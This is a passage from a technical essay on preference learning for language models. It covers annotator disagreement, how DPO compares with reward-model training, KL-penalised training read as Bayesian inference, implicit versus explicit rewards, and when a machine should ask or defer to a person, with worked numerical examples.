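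Asking each person to choose from three answers can reveal the difference. Suppose half the people give A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. By the Boltzmann formula, the first half choose A 87 per cent of the time, B 12 per cent and C 2 per cent, and the second half do the reverse. Together they choose A and C 44 per cent of the time each and B 12 per cent, whereas people with no preference would choose each answer a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, under certain conditions, one choice per person from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of reward functions. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the features vary enough and are independent of who is choosing. Pairs can also be enough if each person compares many different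 pairs, but the number needed grows with the number of weights.

Their experiment shows that annotators' types are harder to learn in practice than to identify in principle. They simulated annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. With two options, the trained models correctly predicted the choices of the two opposite types 52 and 55 per cent of the time. With three options, accuracy rose to 58 per cent for both, still far below the 76 and 77 per cent for models trained with the true types known. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65 to 63 per cent.

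*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average reward in a mixed group either. If 56 per cent of votes favour A over B, everyone may prefer A slightly, with a reward gap of 0.24. The same votes could also come from a group in which four fifths of people choose A 70 per cent of the time and the rest choose it once in 1,000 times. The average gap is then about 0.7 in favour of B. Even this average is meaningful only if the consistency of people's choices measures the strength of their preferences equally well for everyone, which the example of the cent and the careers gives us reason to doubt.

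Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra questions would show whether a split vote comes from stable disagreement, noise or forced choices. If 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, two different people disagree 48 per cent of the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone's answers are noisy in the same way, people disagree with themselves as often as with others. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates is half the variance that comes from stable differences between people. Repeated questions cannot distinguish noise from forced choices, so annotators also need the option not to choose.

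The only tests of this used synthetic data, where answers to a repeated question are independent given the type of person answering. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like firm disagreement.

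## Whether equivalent models make a machine act alike

Even if annotators answered enough repeated questions to settle exactly how often a person prefers each option, a designer would still have to decide what the machine should do with those probabilities. In the earlier example, the person's choices among A, B and C follow odds of 9 to 3 to 1. We can describe these choices with scores of 2 ln 3, ln 3 and 0, or with a distribution that gives A about 69 per cent, B 23 per cent and C 8 per cent, and we can compute either description from the other. But a designer who thinks in scores will usually build a machine that maximises them, and so always chooses A. One who thinks in distributions may build a machine that matches the distribution, and so chooses A only about 69 per cent of the time.

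### Maximising and matching

A machine that maximises the score always answers A, and so would one that used the Nash equilibrium. A machine that matches the distribution gives C, the person's least favourite answer, one time in 13.

Whether a machine should match the odds of people's choices or always give the most likely answer depends partly on why the choices vary. If one person likes A best and sometimes picks C by mistake, a machine that matches the odds will copy the mistake. Suppose instead that the odds describe 13 users, of whom nine like A best, three like B and one likes C. If each user gets a single answer, always giving A provides 69 per cent of users with their favourite, compared with 54 per cent on average for matching. Matching is more useful when people see several answers, such as ten ideas for a story.

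Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does neither. If π is the new model, π₀ the model before training and v(x) the weight of answer x in the odds, DPO's scores fit people's choices perfectly when

β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) = ln v(x) + constant,

and rearranging gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · v(x)^(1/β).

Suppose the original model answers A 10 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 60 per cent. With β = 1, the new weights are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for A, 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for C. Dividing by their total, 2.4, gives 37.5 per cent for A, 37.5 per cent for B and 25 per cent for C.

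The trained model gives A and B equally often, although the person prefers A to B three times out of four. It still predicts that preference correctly, because training has multiplied A's probability by 3.75 and B's by 1.25, a ratio of three to one. A smaller β moves the model further from where it started. At β = 0.5 the model gives A, B and C 71, 24 and 5 per cent of the time. At β = 2 it gives them 21, 37 and 42 per cent of the time, so C is still the most common answer. No value of β gives 69, 23 and 8 per cent from this starting point.

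Dumoulin and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where the answers were numbers and β was 1, 4 or 16, and the trained model behaved as predicted. Whether DPO has found the annotator's implicit preference distribution depends on how the annotator chooses, as in their two readings of it. If the annotator follows Luce's rule, that distribution is 69, 23 and 8 per cent, and DPO has missed it. If the annotator judges improvement on the original model, the distribution is 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent, and DPO has recovered it exactly.

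A designer who believes the first account and wants to match the distribution can score each answer by ln π(x), leaving out the original model. The same comparisons then produce a model that gives the three answers 69, 23 and 8 per cent of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues add that the recovered distribution is not obviously a good policy, so knowing how the annotator chooses is not enough to decide how the machine should answer.

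### Penalised training as inference

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward rarely just maximise it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that a model trained just to maximise the reward would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer, or a few that tie, even if the reward were perfect. They call this distribution collapse. Raheja and Pochhi call it preference collapse, because the model ignores what minorities prefer.

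With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, training instead maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table applies this to the example with β = 1.

| Policy | A, B, C (%) | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10, 30, 60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Always A | 100, 0, 0 | 2.20 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
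| Matching | 69, 23, 8 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| DPO's result | 37.5, 37.5, 25 | 1.24 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

Always answering A is now worse than leaving the model alone, and the best policy is the one that DPO found. To see why, let π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof based on rewriting the objective as

β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

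The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*. In the example, Z is 2.4, so ln Z is about 0.88.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as in the rug example, with starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 multiplied by 9, 3 and 1, and each product divided by the sum of all three. But this posterior gives probabilities for answers, not for hypotheses about what the person wants. If the model answers A 37.5 per cent of the time, that figure is not the probability that the person likes A best, because the calculation takes the reward as known.

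Korbak and colleagues see the main advantage of this reading as separating the task of defining the distribution of answers we want from the task of producing it. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce it, and discarding samples is another. If we keep every A the original model generates, a third of its Bs and a ninth of its Cs, the remaining answers will be 37.5 per cent A, 37.5 per cent B and 25 per cent C, with no training. The distribution we want also need not come from a graded reward. If the only requirement is never to answer C, we can set C's probability to zero and keep A and B in their original proportion, which gives 25 per cent A and 75 per cent B.

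They go on to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. They acknowledge that we can include the penalty in an adjusted reward,

r′(x) = r(x) + β · (ln π₀(x) − ln π(x)),

but consider this only a redescription. The adjusted reward changes as the model changes, and at the optimum it is 0.88 for all three answers, so it no longer shows which one the person prefers.

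This is a good argument that the penalty is essential, but it does not show that the reward is unnecessary. If every answer had the same reward, the best policy would be the original model. Something has to specify how the new distribution should differ from the old one, and in the standard method that is the reward.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on practical choices such as training settings. Real training may stop well short of the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

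The formula can describe people as well as machines. Zeng and colleagues present it as a model of someone who maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. If a person's default were to choose A, B and C 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, but they actually chose them 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent of the time, the formula would recover the scores of 2 ln 3, ln 3 and 0. A Boltzmann model that ignored the default would give A and B equal scores.

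### Why the detour through a reward model can help

In theory, DPO and penalised training on a reward model reach the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for any dataset of comparisons, provided that training finds the exact optimum, that reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring functions, and that the best policies are among those the machine can represent. In practice, training a reward model first often works better, even though the reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it learns from, and the labels it gives to new answers contain no new human judgments.

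*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the methods on summarising text, using small language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The direct method applied DPO to human comparisons. The two-stage method trained a reward model on the same comparisons, generated 25 new summaries of each text, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both methods used the same loss and settings, so the experiment tests the effect of the reward model and the new summaries rather than of a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. Each model's score was how often GPT-4o judged its summary better than one written by a person.

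| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion (%) | Win rate, 2.8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with two passes through the data | 52.2 | – |
| New answers ranked by reward model, starting from original model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| New answers ranked by reward model, starting from DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Extra training does not explain the gap, because DPO and the two-stage method that started from the original model took the same number of training steps. Regularisation does not explain it either, since both used the same kind. The gap also does not seem to arise because redundant new samples make a good policy easier to find. Nearly tripling the number of texts used in the second stage raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent. Nor does the gap seem to depend on reward models benefiting more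 from varied data. When the comparisons were only between the original model's own summaries, a second stage after DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8 to 65.2 per cent.

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that recognising a good summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. If so, the first stage finds a simple reward function and the second considers only policies that are optimal for it, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. They prove that direct training would give the same result if it could search only the smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it except by learning a reward first.

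Some of the evidence supports this. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries did almost as well as one of the same size. They also predicted that the gap between DPO and two-stage training would disappear where judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, the win rate was 21.9 per cent with DPO and 23.2 per cent after a second stage. Another test scored summaries by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a human summary that the model could not see. DPO scored 0.354 and the second stage 0.352.

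The second test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the score depends on a hidden text, neither method may be able to learn much, so we would expect a small gap between them whatever causes the usual one. Both tests also used only the smaller language model. The explanation fits the results, but another explanation of why reward models learn better could fit many of them too.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

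One such account comes from research on how well implicit and explicit rewards judge new answers. An implicit reward is DPO's score for an answer, β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)). A separate reward model computes an explicit reward from the answer's embedding. In the summarisation study, the likelihood of held-out comparisons was 0.526 for the smaller model's implicit reward and 0.593 for the explicit one.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better of two answers higher, averaged over the six language models.

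| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

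The researchers explain the pattern by how each reward changes during training. Suppose that in the training data an answer that begins "Yes" is preferred to one that begins "No". Training has to make the word "Yes" more probable to raise the first answer's implicit reward. The probabilities of all the words that could occupy that position sum to one, so an answer that begins "Certainly" may become less probable and its implicit reward may fall, although it means the same thing. An explicit reward depends on the answer's embedding, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, so the scores of the "Yes" and "Certainly" answers both rise.

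A small experiment shows how large the effect can be. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Random ranking would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, so the implicit rewards consistently ranked the paraphrases the wrong way round.

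Swamy and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards fit comparisons less well because the model has to learn something as complicated as how to write good answers. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to, which challenges this part of the explanation based on judging and writing. A model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For example, if β is 1 and δ is ln 9, a model that originally writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts can judge perfectly while still writing one at most nine times in a billion.

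One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward, but the same model generated no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may explain why one training method produces better answers than the other. Their objection concerns only how accurately the two rewards rank answers. Both mechanisms could contribute. For chat models tested on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did better by almost 10 percentage points, so neither kind of reward is better everywhere.

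### When direct training does better

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage method with DPO when the reward model, the policy model or both are limited in what they can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the best policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If both are limited but can represent the same things, the two methods perform equally. Otherwise, which method does better depends on which learned reward is better.

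In the example, penalised training and DPO can produce different policies when the machine's choice of policy is limited. Suppose the machine has to give A and C equal probability. With the correct reward, penalised training finds the best policy available, which is 31 per cent A, 38 per cent B and 31 per cent C. DPO finds the same policy if every pair is equally common in the data. But if the pairs come from the original model, comparisons of B with C are six times as common as comparisons of A with B. DPO then fits the B and C comparisons more closely and ends at 29 per cent A, 41 per cent B and 29 per cent C.

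Shi and colleagues also find a difference when data are limited, even if both models can represent the truth. In their construction, if the reward depends on only 5 of 1,000 features, the error of DPO with n comparisons shrinks no faster than 1,000/n. A reward model fitted to use few features can achieve an error of roughly 5 · ln(1,000)/n, or about 35/n, ignoring constants and smaller factors. DPO loses this advantage because the reward's dependence on few features is no longer apparent when the reward is expressed through a policy.

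In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and found some support for each method. They trained language models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. As DPO moved the model further from the original, it kept getting better at predicting held-out comparisons, but its win rate against the original model rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the run. However, at similar small divergences from the original, the DPO model had the higher win rate.

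He and colleagues attribute this to the data each method learns from. DPO uses real human judgments, but only of answers in a fixed dataset. The two-stage method learns from the model's current answers, but relies on a reward model to estimate how people would judge them.

A fixed dataset can cause trouble. Suppose that people compared only A and B in the example. DPO with β = 1 then fits the data perfectly whenever the new model gives A and B equal probability. The probabilities of A, B and C could be 45, 45 and 10 per cent, or 5, 5 and 90 per cent. The comparisons cannot show that the second model has drifted towards a bad answer. Generating new answers would reveal how often the model produces C, but the machine would still depend on a reward model trained without any judgments of C.

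### Acting while unsure what the person wants

So far we have assumed that the machine has a single score for each answer. A machine that keeps several hypotheses about the person has to combine them, and the scale of a reward then matters even if it doesn't affect the predicted choices.

Suppose two people share a machine. The first chooses A, B and C at odds of 9 to 3 to 1, and the second at odds of 1 to 3 to 9. The machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to the first person being the one asking and 40 per cent to the second. Dividing the scores by ln 3 and multiplying β by ln 3 keeps the numbers simple, giving the first person scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the second person scores of 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for C, so the machine should answer A.

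Tripling the second person's scores, to 0, 3 and 6, and dividing their β by three leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. But the averages become 1.2 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.4 for C, so the machine should answer C. Any factor above 1.5 changes the decision. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not change the decision, because it would shift every average equally.

Comparisons alone don't determine this scale, so a designer has to choose it. One way is to assign 1 to each person's favorite answer and 0 to their least favorite, but this assumes that the choice matters equally to both people.

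Averaging probabilities gives the same result whatever the scale of the scores, but it also makes an assumption about how much each person's preferences count. A random user from this pair prefers A to C with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and A to B with probability 0.55. The rule therefore favours A even if C would only mildly disappoint the first person and A would make the second person ill.

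The machine could instead ask which answer the person wants. The table gives the average result before subtracting any penalty for asking. In the row for randomising, the machine averages the two people's choice distributions and draws an answer from the averaged distribution.

| What the machine does | Second person's scores 0, 1, 2 | Second person's scores 0, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.20 | 1.20 |
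| Always answers C | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Randomises: 45% A, 23% B, 32% C | 1.02 | 1.73 |
| Lets the person choose, with their usual errors | 1.62 | 2.91 |
| Asks and gets a reliable answer | 2.00 | 3.60 |

If answers are reliable and asking carries no penalty, asking the person what they want is best whichever scale is right. If asking carries a penalty, the scale matters again, because asking improves on the best single answer by 0.8 with the first set of scores and 1.2 with the second. Randomising between answers does worse than the best single answer in both columns, so it is no substitute for asking.

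As Benavoli and colleagues show, a machine that expects a person to make mistakes will defer to them only if it is uncertain what the person wants, and a reward model that makes a single prediction per answer does not represent this uncertainty. They also prove that a machine will always remain under the supervision of a fully rational person. In their game, the person first sends the machine information about their preferences and has no incentive to misreport them, but the best strategy can change if communicating lowers the payoff.

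Suppose the machine in the example must either answer A or let the person choose, with their usual errors. With the first set of scores, it should answer A only if it is more than about 81 per cent sure that the first person is asking. With the second set, the threshold is about 93 per cent. Both sets predict the same choices, so the machine cannot learn from those choices which threshold to use.
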